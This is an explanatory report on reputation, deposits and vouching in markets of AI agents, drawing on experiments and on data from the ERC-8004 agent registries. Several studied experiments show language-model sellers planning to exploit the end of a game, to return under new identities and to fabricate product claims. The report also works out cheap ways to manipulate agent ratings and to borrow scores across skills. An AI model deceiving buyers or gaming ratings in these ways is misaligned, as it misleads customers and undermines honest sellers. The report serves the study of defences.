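To see whether AI agents would plan similar moves, Lei and colleagues built a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4o model played every buyer and seller. Sellers earned $4 for honestly selling a good product and $6 for passing off a poor one as good. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, and their ratings appeared after a delay. Before the sellers acted, the researchers questioned them about their plans. All the sellers intended to exploit the end of the game. The researchers also detected plans to return under a new identity in 63% of cases, to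 exploit the first rounds before ratings appeared in 43%, and to exploit differences in the value of sales in 23%.

Agents' stated plans are weaker evidence than their conduct, and asking them about an opportunity may itself suggest that they use it. In the market itself, about 46 of 357 sales (13%) involved a misrepresented product. These figures are averages over five runs with a single model, so they don't show how common such behaviour is among AI agents in general.

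*Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025), presented at the information systems conference ICIS, reports an experiment in which human buyers dealt with AI sellers. It had 250 participants and about 5,000 rounds of product sales, and compared ratings alone with ratings plus "truth warrants", deposits that sellers could stake on their advertising claims. According to Lei and colleagues' summary, sellers driven by language models advertised deceptively when ratings were the only safeguard, and adding warrants reduced the deception and raised honest sellers' profits.

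A draft from the same research group, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), describes a very similar game in more detail. The game also had 250 participants, with 5,208 rounds, but the data may not be the same, because the sellers were bots following fixed scripts. Half the participants bought in a market with ratings only and half in a market with optional warrants. In each of seven rounds, they could buy up to three of seven products, all advertised as high quality.

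Without a warrant, every product sold for 10 points. A good one was worth 14 to the buyer and cost the seller 6 to make, while a poor one was worth 6 and cost 2. Passing off a poor product as a good one therefore earned the seller 8 points instead of 4. The scripts covered several of the attacks in the table. One bot was honest until the last round, another alternated good and poor products, and sellers could take a new brand name for free. A seller offering a warrant charged 12 points and staked 8, which it lost if a buyer successfully challenged its claim. A cheating seller that lost its stake earned 2 points, while an honest one earned 6.

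Products with warrants sold better, and their sellers made a first sale about 3.3 rounds sooner. The draft describes a warrant as nearly twice as effective as a reputation, but that ratio depends on the units, because it compares having a warrant with a one-unit change in net ratings. Total sales were 11.4% lower in the market with warrants, and buyers did worse overall. The researchers attribute this largely to their design, which raised the price of warranted goods by 20% without giving buyers more money. Some buyers also wasted money challenging true claims.

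False claims became less common with warrants, but the difference had not yet been tested statistically in the draft. Results from scripted bots also cannot show how an AI seller would adapt. The conditions favoured both mechanisms, because software assigned every rating correctly and an infallible judge settled every challenge. Real ratings and judges are less reliable.

Lei and colleagues tested warrants with AI agents as both buyers and sellers. Misrepresented products fell from 46 of 357 sales to 14 of 462. This supports the idea that a penalty tied to a specific claim can work even when a seller plans to leave or change its name, as long as buyers can prove the claim false.

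### Carrying a record from one skill to another

An auditor may be good at checking web pages but bad at checking payment software, and a single score hides the difference. Xia and Wang (2026) study giving each agent a separate score for each skill instead in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*

In published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which AI agents operate everyday apps, fourteen agents attempted the same 168 tasks. The best agent for phone tasks was not the best for payments or music. Giving every task to the best agent overall would have produced a success rate of 48.8%, and choosing the best agent for each app would have raised it to 54.2%. This comparison uses the same tasks to choose the best agents and to measure them, so it probably overstates the gain. On a harder set of tasks, scoring agents separately for each app gave almost no advantage.

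The drawback of separate scores is that each rests on fewer jobs. Xia and Wang therefore borrow evidence from related skills. With one related skill, their formula is

score = (*n*₁*o*₁ + *βn*₂*o*₂) / (*n*₁ + *βn*₂)

Here *n*₁ is the number of jobs in the skill that the buyer needs, *o*₁ is the average result of those jobs, and *n*₂ and *o*₂ are the same quantities for the related skill. The weight *β* sets how much a related job counts. Suppose an auditor has succeeded in one of two payment audits and in 18 of 20 web audits. With *β* at 0.1, the 20 web audits count as two, and the score for payment audits is (1 + 1.8)/(2 + 2), or 0.70. The payment audits alone would give 0.50, and a single score for all 22 audits would be 0.86.

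Borrowing helps when agents differ greatly, direct evidence is scarce and ability in one skill predicts ability in the other. In a simulation with one job per agent in each skill, borrowing reduced regret from 0.176 to 0.107. Regret is the difference in true ability between the best available agent and the chosen agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the skills were unrelated, borrowing with a fixed weight made choices slightly worse.

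Borrowing also lets an attacker use an easily earned record in one skill to get work in another. Xia and Wang added to the AppWorld data an imaginary agent with perfect results in a note-taking app and no ability or experience in phone tasks. Scores in the two skills were highly correlated (0.86), so borrowing between them seemed justified. The attacker was chosen for the phone tasks, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94. Its note-taking record could be genuine, so checking that record would not expose it.

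One perfect note-taking job is enough to give an agent a perfect phone score when *n*₁ is zero. The formula then becomes *βn*₂*o*₂/*βn*₂, which equals *o*₂ because the weight and the number of jobs cancel out. Limiting how many note-taking jobs count, or reducing *β* without setting it to zero, therefore makes no difference. Setting *β* according to the measured correlation also failed, because the correlation was real.

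The attack takes so little work partly because the formula treats a tenth of a job as conclusive. If the formula started with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, as the Beta formula does, one perfect note-taking job would give a phone score of only 1.1/2.1, or 0.52. The attacker would then need 67 perfect note-taking jobs to overtake an honest agent with 22 successes in 24 phone jobs, judged on those jobs alone. Xia and Wang did not test this remedy, which would make the attack take more work but would not prevent it.

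They propose a stricter rule, under which an agent with no direct experience of a skill may not borrow evidence for it. This brought regret back to 0, but an attacker can get around the rule by taking one phone job and failing it, because it then has direct experience and may borrow again. With 64 perfect note-taking jobs, its score is 6.4/7.4, or 0.86, which was enough to win the phone tasks. If the note-taking jobs cost ten cents each, the attacker pays $6.40. It needs more of these jobs when its honest competitors are stronger.

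The calculations use recorded, software-checked benchmark results, so they do not cover markets where an attacker can also fake its customers' ratings. Even with reliable results, the rule can put honest agents at a disadvantage. A skilled web auditor that moves into payment software gets no credit for its earlier work until someone hires it for a first payment audit, so it starts at much the same disadvantage as any other newcomer.

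## Did a public reputation registry for AI agents produce trustworthy scores?

AI agents have had a public system for rating one another since January 2026, when the first ERC-8004 registries went live. These record agents' identities and ratings on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. Anyone can read the ledger and, for a small fee, add entries that nobody can delete. A buyer's agent can look up an unfamiliar auditor there without relying on a company like eBay to keep the records. Outsiders can also check how many of the ratings look genuine.

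De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft of the *ERC-8004* standard in August 2025. According to The Block's *Ethereum to launch standard for AI agent economy on mainnet this week*, De Rossi was head of AI at MetaMask, which makes cryptocurrency wallets, and Crapis was AI lead at the Ethereum Foundation. They wanted agents from different organisations to be able to find and assess one another without an existing relationship.

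### What the registries record

The standard describes three registries, which are programs that run on the blockchain. The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file with the agent's name, its description and the addresses where other software can reach it. The number is a token that its owner can sell, and the buyer also gets the feedback attached to it. This makes it easy to trade established identities, though the sales are visible on the ledger.

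The reputation registry stores feedback on agents. A reviewer submits a number and can add two tags that state what it measures, such as "quality" or "uptime", and a link to a file with further evidence, such as proof of payment. Anyone can reply to feedback. Withdrawn feedback stays in the registry but is marked as revoked. Anyone except an agent's owner and authorised operators may rate it, but this rule applies to account addresses, so an owner can get round it by opening another account.

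The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by a validator that repeats the job. The standard leaves others to set penalties for dishonest validators, and it doesn't specify how to turn feedback into a score or how to keep out false reviewers.

Earlier drafts were stricter about feedback. In the first draft, an agent that accepted a client's task also authorised that client to review the agent. A later draft on Ethereum's website kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The version that went live had neither restriction. The authorisation rule could not have stopped self-praise, because an agent can authorise its own fake clients, a weakness noted in the later draft. But it would have stopped strangers from complaining about an agent that had never accepted a task from them.

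### What the first months of records contained

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and reputation record on three blockchains: Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base. Their data run from the launch (29 January on Ethereum, 3 February on the other two) to 13 May 2026. They also downloaded the linked files and examined payments and fees.

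| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with any feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
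| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median fee for posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Few of the 173,473 registered agents appear to offer anything. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file. A single description, of a trading agent that works across several blockchains, accounted for 49,187 agents, almost all on BSC. Even the small shares with a listed service may overstate the number of working agents, because the researchers checked only that the file listed a service, although the study's abstract describes these services as live.

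The ratings are also hard to combine, because reviewers used the number field for different things. Of the 764 values above 100 on Base, 730 were revenue figures. Other reviewers entered 1 for yes and 0 for no. If an auditor has a quality rating of 96 out of 100 and a 1 confirming that it is online, its average is 48.5. Combining only ratings with the same tag does not fully solve this, because among 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review", some seem to be out of 5 and others out of 100.

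Xiong and colleagues recommend a public list that sets the unit and permitted range of each tag. Some outside services already apply their own rules. QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Explorer*, for example, counts only values from 0 to 100 under approved tags. These include "responseTime", so an agent that answers in 90 milliseconds could outscore one that answers in 10, unless reviewers convert the times into scores first.

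An agent's score on one blockchain is also a poor predictor of its score on another. For 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base, the correlation was only 0.05. Nearly all of them scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, which leaves little variation to correlate, but their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100. A buyer could judge the same agent very differently depending on which blockchain's ratings they checked.

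Almost no feedback came with evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. Xiong and colleagues looked in the linked files for proof of payment or a reference to a task. They also found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent anyone the type of payment that x402 uses. Some of the others may still have dealt with the agents they rated, either by using a free service or by paying from a different account. In the developers' discussion *ERC-8004*, for example, one participant describes company agents whose payments a financial custodian signs with its own key. But a buyer who sees only the rating cannot tell whether the reviewer invented it.

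### How to move an average

The reputation registry has a function that averages the ratings of an agent. Suppose the agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*. An attacker can move the mean to any target *t* with one more rating of

(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

To raise an average of 50 across 20 ratings to 90, an attacker needs to submit a single rating of 890 (21 × 90 − 20 × 50). The registry accepts this because it allows any number between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸. A long honest record does not protect an agent. The agent with the most feedback in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its mean to zero.

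If the registry capped ratings at 100, the attacker would need several. The number of perfect ratings required is

*n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*)

rounded up to a whole number. In the example this is 20 × 40/10, or 80. At the median fees, 80 ratings cost $4.40 on Ethereum, 34 cents on BSC and 22 cents on Base. Damaging a good agent takes fewer. If 20 ratings average 90, an attacker can bring the mean down to 50 with 16 zeros.

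Most agents have far fewer than 20 ratings, so the attack is usually even cheaper. Xiong and colleagues considered ratings that seemed to use a 0–100 scale and found that the median agent on each blockchain needed only one more perfect rating to reach a mean of 90. On Base, that rating costs about a quarter of a cent. The median Base agent with traceable income had received $0.70 in x402 payments, 259 times that cost. However, the $0.70 is the agent's total earnings, not the extra income from a better score, so the comparison does not show that manipulation is profitable.

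The researchers recommend replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme ratings. The median is the middle rating, so adding an 890 to twenty ratings of 50 leaves it at 50. But a median offers less protection than a capped mean against a crowd of false reviewers. Twenty-one ratings of 100 would outnumber the twenty 50s and raise the median to 100, whereas it would take 80 of them to raise the capped mean to 90. A registry that uses a median therefore also needs to limit how many ratings an attacker can add.

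One such limit is a cap on each reviewer's influence. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times. Counting each reviewer once would reduce this to a single rating, but attackers could respond by opening more accounts. One operator on Base had already funded 80 accounts that each gave ten scores of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them did nothing afterwards. Xiong and colleagues therefore suggest applying the cap to groups of accounts that share a funding source or a verified identity.

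They also recommend that every rating refer to a payment or task that others can verify. Like verified purchases on Amazon, this would deter false complaints more than it would deter self-praise. A rival would have to spend $3,200 to give 16 ratings of zero to an auditor that charges $200 per job, while an auditor that hired itself would lose only the fees. The registry would have to check that the money reached the rated agent before the reviewer posted the rating, or proof of payment would not work. It currently does not check the optional payment field.

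Xiong and colleagues also recommend making it more expensive to influence a score as the sums at stake rise, for instance by requiring a deposit. They did not build or test any of these changes. They say future work should examine how the changes would affect new agents, which would find it harder to collect ratings that count.

### How many of the reviewers were false?

To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account back to the account that first funded it, then to the account that first funded that one, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose money came from the same origin. This is a reasonable approach, since someone who opens many accounts has to fund them all.

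Independent people can also share a funder. Two strangers who buy cryptocurrency from the same exchange may both receive it from the exchange's account. Companies that set up accounts for their customers create the same pattern. The researchers excluded funding by smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, but exchanges often pay out from ordinary accounts. The flagged percentages are therefore better evidence of shared funding than of deception.

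For some groups, including the 80 short-lived accounts on Base, the reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence that they were not independent customers. Nine reviewers on Ethereum with a common funder, for example, posted 90 ratings of just three agents, and 89% of the ratings were 100.

The case on BSC is less clear. One group of 20 accounts wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all feedback on BSC. Most of its ratings were 70, which would be an odd choice for faking praise. The group might have been an automated rating service or a test. For BSC agents with feedback from both flagged and unflagged reviewers, the flagged feedback lowered scores by a median of 9.1 points. On Ethereum, it raised scores by a median of 11.0. Whatever the BSC group's purpose, its ratings probably do not represent 20 independent opinions.

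The payment records on Base raise another doubt about the flags. Flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the 770 ratings that cited a payment, the same as their share of ratings without evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that citing a payment is weak evidence that feedback is genuine, because reviewers can enter whatever they like. Yet 668 of the citations matched real payments into an account that one commerce platform uses to hold money for all its jobs. Some reviewers may have paid their own agents or copied other people's payments from the public ledger. Others may have been real customers who happened to share a funder. The shared account makes it hard to tell which agent eventually received a payment.

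The study shows that scores were easy to manipulate and that many had little independent support, but it did not measure whether any buyer relied on a manipulated score or lost money as a result.

### The designers' defence

The designers saw their contribution as making raw feedback public in a common format. They expected other services to assess reviewers and calculate more sophisticated scores, and did not intend the raw average to be a trust score. The later draft on Ethereum's website warns that a summary of all reviewers' ratings is vulnerable to Sybil attacks. In the version that went live, the summary function requires users to list which reviewers to include, a rule that Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0* repeats for programmers who use its library.

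This is a fair answer to the attack with a rating of 890, which works only if the buyer includes the attacker among the reviewers. It is less convincing as a defence of the system buyers actually had, because a buyer must already know which reviewers are honest to choose them, and Xiong and colleagues found that the expected services for assessing reviewers did not yet exist. The registry also supplies a list of everyone who has rated an agent, which a careless buyer can pass straight to the summary function. Even careful filtering cannot recover evidence that no reviewer recorded.

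The registry's public format made the problems easier to find. Xiong and colleagues could trace reviewers' funding from public records, whereas He and colleagues had to join private groups to find fake reviews on Amazon.

### Other counts and later changes

Other studies without shared funding also support the finding that independent feedback is scarce. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) examined the first 10,000 agents registered on Ethereum, using records up to 9 April from *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026). Only 67 of the agents listed a service, and 628 had any feedback. One reviewer wrote 65.8% of the feedback. Only 18 agents had feedback from more than one reviewer. The other 610 rated agents had one reviewer each, so a median across reviewers or a cap on each reviewer would have changed little for them.

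OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found a similar pattern two months later. It counted 34,338 agents on Ethereum up to 9 June, of which 95% had no feedback and only 179 had more than one reviewer. Registered agents rarely rated one another. Most feedback came from ordinary accounts, which software can also operate, so the records do not show how much of it people wrote. In a reply to the post, one reader suggested that agents might coordinate and evaluate each other elsewhere, leaving little trace on the blockchain.

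Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 feedback records across 26 blockchains on 3 August. Base had about ten records per identity, while BSC had one for every twenty identities. These counts are not directly comparable with those Xiong and colleagues found in May, so the apparent rapid growth since then is uncertain. Jin and colleagues, who took their counts from a registry index, found fewer identities on Base and less than half as much feedback on BSC, but more than three times as much feedback on Base. They did not check how much of the Base feedback came from independent reviewers.

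The registries have continued to spread. 0G Labs (2026) reports that its blockchain joined the official list of contracts in June, with identity and reputation registries. Another blockchain, Monad, lists the validation registry as "coming soon" in its documentation. The company Nillion offers a network of computers that checks whether agents are online. This could help buyers avoid empty registrations, but it does not test the quality of an agent's work.

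Developers have also proposed better ways to calculate scores. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would combine an agent's feedback from several blockchains and give full weight only to agents with at least 1,024 records. It would also add lasting penalties for misconduct, which ERC-8004 lacks. But rewarding agents with many ratings favours whoever can post them cheaply, and 1,024 ratings cost $2.76 at the median fee on Base.

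In a mid-2026 exchange, also titled *ERC-8004*, developers considered the number of different reviewers instead. One proposal was to mark a score as low-confidence unless the agent had more than ten reviewers and more than three reviewers for every ten ratings. On Ethereum, an attacker could meet both conditions with 11 new accounts that each posted one rating, for about 60 cents in fees plus the cost of funding the accounts. By OB-David's count, at most 35 of the 34,338 agents on Ethereum could have met both conditions in June.

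## Can raters and sellers be paid or penalised into honesty?

Most agents on ERC-8004 have no independent ratings, and a better formula for combining ratings cannot supply the missing ones. A market could instead pay clients for honest ratings. It could also require deposits from sellers, so that even an agent without a reputation would have something at risk.

### Paying for honest ratings

Clients lose little by staying silent or rating too kindly, because honest ratings mostly benefit other people. If the truth about an auditor soon became public, a market could pay the clients whose ratings matched it. For cases where the truth stays private or emerges too late, *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposes peer prediction, a method that compares each client's rating with another client's.

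Paying clients for agreeing with each other would not make them honest. Suppose half of all auditors are good and satisfy 85% of their clients, while the rest are poor and satisfy 45%. A client who received a bad audit should conclude that the auditor is probably poor. But there is still a 54% chance that the next client will be satisfied, so a client who is paid only for agreeing has an incentive to report being satisfied too.

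In peer prediction, the system uses each client's report to forecast how likely the next client is to be satisfied. The first client's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that this forecast gave to the next client's actual report.

| First client's report | Forecast that the next client reports "good" | Score if the next report is "good" | Score if it is "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 71% | −0.34 | −1.24 |
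| Bad | 54% | −0.62 | −0.78 |

A dissatisfied client can expect −0.69 points for an honest report (0.54 × −0.62 + 0.46 × −0.78) and −0.75 for a false one. Satisfied clients also do best by reporting honestly, as long as they expect the next client to do the same. The system can add a constant to make all payments positive, and multiply the scores to make careful evaluation worth the effort.

The multiplier may have to be large. In this example, a client who always reports "good" without examining the audit averages −0.66 points, while one who examines it and reports honestly averages −0.63. If the examination costs $1, each point must be worth more than $40 to make it worthwhile, and a single rating could then change a client's pay by over $35.

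The system must also know the probabilities in advance. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) lists this as one of two main obstacles to using peer prediction in practice. Sellers are harder to rate than products, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, because a seller can treat one client well and the next badly. One client's experience may then predict little about another's.

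### When raters agree on an empty answer

The other obstacle is that uninformative answers can score as well as honest ones, or better. If every client reports "good" regardless of what happened, each scores −0.34, well above the honest average of −0.63. A dissatisfied client who reports "bad" while the others report "good" scores only −0.62.

Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the comparison rater at random after the reports arrive, but this wouldn't stop clients who all plan to say "good", since they don't need to know whose report will count. Another suggestion is to fund each client's reward from the other clients' payments, so that they cannot all earn more by colluding, although colluding would still save them the effort of examining the audit. A third is to have an outside expert investigate suspicious patterns.

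Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested peer prediction on about 2,000 online workers. In one version, groups of three played 20 rounds, and in each round every player privately received one of two kinds of sweet and reported which it was. Each player could expect a bonus of $0.91 if everyone was honest, but would get $1.50 if everyone always claimed to have M&M's. The share of groups that always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%, while no more than 5% settled on honesty.

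In another version, with groups of four, identical claims earned only $0.15, compared with an expected $0.50 for honesty. Players largely avoided identical claims, but no group settled on honesty. Two thirds of the workers who played alone for a flat $0.90 were honest throughout. But honesty took no effort in this game, and flat pay would give a client no reason to spend an hour examining an audit.

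Better payment rules can encourage honesty in some settings. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that when there are only two possible observations, a modified rule can make honesty pay more than any other stable pattern of reporting. But *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that a rule that doesn't require knowing the probabilities in advance cannot guarantee this if raters share an easy clue. For example, clients could all rate audit reports by their length.

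They recommend a simpler scheme in which a trusted evaluator rates a random sample of the work. Raters earn more for agreeing with the evaluator on that sample and get flat pay for the rest. Honesty can then be a rater's best choice whatever the other raters do. This scheme also needs fewer trusted evaluations than combining spot checks with any of the peer-prediction rules they examined.

The same problem with majorities arises with language models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, scored each model's answer by how much it helped a separate model predict the other models' answers. Training on these scores restored most of the accuracy that a model had lost after being trained to deceive. But in a test with four models, the deceptive ones scored higher than the honest ones once they made up at least half of the group. With a smaller predicting model,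 the honest models still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. An operator that can create raters at will can easily supply a majority.

### Deposits and escrow

Sellers can back their claims with money. In an escrow, the buyer pays a third party, which holds the money until the seller has done the work. The third party can be a company or a program on a blockchain.

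The company that needs a code audit might use an escrow like this:

1. The company and the auditor agree on what counts as a proper audit, who will judge disputes and how long the company has to complain.
2. The company pays the $200 fee into escrow, and the auditor adds a deposit.
3. The auditor delivers its report.
4. If nobody complains in time, the auditor receives the fee and gets its deposit back.
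5. If someone complains, the judge examines the evidence. An auditor that loses the case forfeits the deposit, and the company gets its fee back.

The judge may be a person, a panel, another AI agent or a program that runs an agreed test. A program can judge a contract to supply an input that crashes the code, but not a contract to search thoroughly.

### How often must someone check?

Suppose a lie gains the seller *g* if nobody catches it and costs *L* if someone does, both compared with being honest. If checks catch lies with probability *p*, lying doesn't pay when

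*pL* > (1 − *p*)*g*

or, equivalently, when *p* > *g*/(*g* + *L*). With *g* = $10 and *L* = $90, *p* must exceed 10/100, or 10%. A larger penalty can therefore replace some of the checking.

An honest auditor earns $40 from a $200 audit, while one that skips the work saves $160 in costs. If escrow only withholds the fee, a cheat that gets caught loses just the $40 it could have earned honestly, so the company would have to check more than 80% of audits to make cheating less profitable than honest work. If the cheat also lost a deposit of just over $1,400, checking 10% would be enough.

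This calculation assumes that a cheat loses its gains when caught. An auditor that uses a hidden flaw to steal $50,000 may keep the money even if the judge later rules against it. If half of such thefts are discovered, the deposit would have to exceed $100,000 to deter them, which is absurd for a $200 job.

Even a $1,400 deposit may be too much for an honest newcomer. A hidden flaw can take a year to surface, so the deposit may have to stay in place that long. Borrowing $1,400 for a year at 10% interest costs $140, more than three times the profit on the audit. Like entry fees, deposits can therefore keep out competent auditors who have little money.

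### Who judges the judge?

Judges make mistakes. In the earlier example, where *g* is $10 and *L* is $90, the minimum checking rate rises from 10% to 14% if the judge recognises only 80% of lies and wrongly convicts 10% of the honest sellers it checks. Honest sellers also lose an average of about $1.27 per job to wrong verdicts, and will raise their prices to cover this or leave.

Judges can also take bribes. A guilty auditor that stands to lose its $200 fee and $1,400 deposit would pay up to $1,600 for a favourable verdict. Someone could review a tenth of the judge's decisions, but that reviewer must be honest too. The same rule then implies that a corrupt judge must lose more than $14,400 when a review exposes the bribe.

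Forfeited deposits can make false accusations profitable. If an accuser who wins receives both the fee and the deposit, and a tenth of false accusations succeed, each false accusation earns $160 on average. Requiring accusers to put up about $180 would remove the profit, but it would also discourage honest clients who have little money or weak proof. Destroying the deposit instead of giving it to the accuser would reduce the average gain to $20.

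For very small purchases, a judge may cost more than the purchase. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, found that the median of 66 million x402 payments between March and August 2026 was one cent. They note that using evaluators in EIP-8183, an Ethereum proposal for escrow, can involve fees and minimum amounts, such as $1.00, that are much larger than these payments.

Random checks would reduce the cost. If a check costs $1 and covers one purchase in 1,000, it adds a tenth of a cent to the average purchase. A seller that gains one cent per lie would then earn an average of $9.99 from 999 lies before a check caught it. A $10 deposit could therefore deter it if the verdict came at once. If the verdict took a day, a fast seller could make thousands more sales before it arrived. Buyers and sellers would also have to agree on the scheme before trading, which Ramji and colleagues consider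 an obstacle in open markets.

### Penalties based only on complaints

A marketplace that cannot afford judges could lower a seller's reputation whenever complaints rise. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated markets built from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. In each market, 30 sellers run by language models wrote product listings over five or six rounds. Each seller saw its rivals' listings and some of its own product's true attributes, and could add other claims. The researchers counted an added claim as a fabrication if the product's full record did not support it.

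The models were Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling them to be honest helped little, and 63% to 80% of the claims they added under competitive pressure were still fabricated. Fabrication also gave sellers an advantage, because language-model buyers preferred listings with false features in at least 80% of comparisons.

The marketplace saw only complaints, some of them mistaken. After each round, it reduced the seller's reputation *r*, which ran from 0 to 1, by

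*c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

Here *D* is the complaint rate, *c* sets the overall severity, and *τ* is the complaint rate that the marketplace forgives. The researchers set *τ* at about 7.5%, above the 5% of satisfied customers who complained by mistake. They set *λ* at about 3.6 because they assumed that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so each complaint against them should count for more. For a complaint rate of 17.5%, the penalty would be 0.46*c* for a seller with a perfect reputation and 0.28*c* for one with a reputation of 0.5. Reputation recovered gradually, and a seller with a lower reputation sold less.

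Yang and colleagues told sellers to maximise long-run sales and explained that sales depended on reputation. In theory, the sellers should have noticed their losses and stopped lying. The researchers compared four conditions to find out whether they did.

| Complaints lower reputation | Message added to the seller's instructions | Effect on fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Baseline |
| No | Generic advice to review the last listing | Almost none |
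| Yes | The same generic advice | Almost none |
| Yes | A reminder that reputation and sales fell after the last change, with advice to reverse it | 17 to 62 percentage points lower |

The penalty alone therefore barely changed the sellers' behaviour. When a reminder stayed in the instructions after the first loss, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 points in the two open models, Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. When the reminder appeared only in rounds that followed a loss, sellers resumed fabricating as soon as their reputations recovered.

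Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to self-interest rather than obedience. The reminder never mentioned honesty, and the sellers had to work out which claims had hurt them, which supports this reading. But the reminder did tell them what to do, and no group received it without a penalty, so the experiment cannot rule out obedience. Missing information was not the whole problem either, because fabrication stayed near 50% when the instructions stated in every round that false claims lead to complaints and lost sales.

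All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond better. The reasoning models in Zhu and colleagues' gossip game did change their behaviour when their reputations were at stake. A marketplace also cannot rely on the reminder, because a dishonest operator can remove it from its agent's instructions.

The penalty can still protect buyers from a seller that keeps lying, because the seller's falling reputation reduces its sales. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty but lost 4% to 11% under five alternatives. It also gave the best overall result for all four models, counting both misled buyers and honest sellers' losses. However, every seller in these comparisons received the reminder.

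Because some complaints are forgiven, a liar who calculated perfectly could stay just below the threshold and mislead about 2% of buyers, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints became four times as common. When the researchers told language models to try this, the models misjudged the threshold and lost reputation, but they still misled 24% to 35% of buyers. An honest seller with a 5% complaint rate is only 2.5 percentage points below the threshold, so rivals could trigger the penalty with a modest number of false complaints.

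## What does a vouch add, and how do vouching networks fail?

A competent auditor with no ratings and no money for a deposit may still know someone the buyer trusts. That person can vouch for the auditor in a signed public statement. How much the buyer learns from the vouch depends on which other auditors that person would have vouched for.

Suppose again that 30 of every 100 auditors are competent, and that a voucher who knows them all would vouch for 60% of the competent ones and 10% of the rest. The voucher would then vouch for 18 competent auditors and 7 incompetent ones, so an auditor with a vouch has a 72% chance of being competent. A second vouch from an equally discerning person who judged independently would raise the chance to 94%, which is enough for the company that needs more than 90%. If the second person copied the first, the chance would stay at 72%. If vouchers agreed to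 vouch for everyone who asked, an auditor with a vouch would have the same 30% chance of being competent as any other auditor.

### Four things a vouch can mean

| What the voucher asserts | What the voucher needs to know | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| This key belongs to this person | That the key and the person's identity match | Whether the person is honest or able |
| This person is honest | How the person behaves when cheating would pay | Whether the person can do the job |
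| This agent is competent | How its earlier work of the same kind turned out | Whether it will report everything it finds |
| This person vouches carefully | How the person checks others before vouching | Whether the person is good at anything else |

Confusing vouches for identity, honesty and competence causes errors. Someone who signs an auditor's key after checking it against a passport learns nothing about the auditor's work, so a buyer who takes the signature as praise for that work is mistaken. Chains of vouches make this mistake easier. If a friend says that Ben is honest, and Ben says that the auditor is competent, the buyer still doesn't know whether Ben can judge audits.

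The best-known vouching network distinguishes two of these meanings. Its members use PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), encryption software that Phil Zimmermann developed in the early 1990s, or GnuPG, a free program that works the same way. The GnuPG handbook uses "validity" for the belief that a key belongs to the person named on it, and "trust" for the belief that this person checks other people's keys properly. According to the handbook, the program itself uses "trust" for both.

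### How the PGP web of trust works

Anyone can publish a key under someone else's name, so PGP users need a way to find out whose key they have. A user called Ana would go through these steps:

1. Ana gets Ben's public key and compares its fingerprint, a short hash of the key, with the one that Ben gives her in person.
2. She signs Ben's key with her own private key, which tells others that she believes the key is his.
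3. She records how carefully she thinks Ben checks other people's keys. The options are unknown, not trusted, marginally trusted and fully trusted.
4. Her software works out which other keys to accept. Under the classic rule, it accepts a key if Ana signed it herself, or if one fully trusted or three marginally trusted people signed it. Those people's own keys must be valid, and the chain of signatures back to Ana can have at most five steps.

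Say Ana has signed the keys of Ben, Carla and Dev and trusts each of them marginally. All three have signed the key of an auditor named Farah, so Ana's software accepts it. Without Dev's signature, the software would accept Farah's key only if Ana trusted Ben or Carla fully. Farah has signed the key of her colleague Gil. Ana's software rejects Gil's key at first because Ana hasn't indicated how carefully Farah checks keys, but accepts it once Ana marks Farah as fully trusted.

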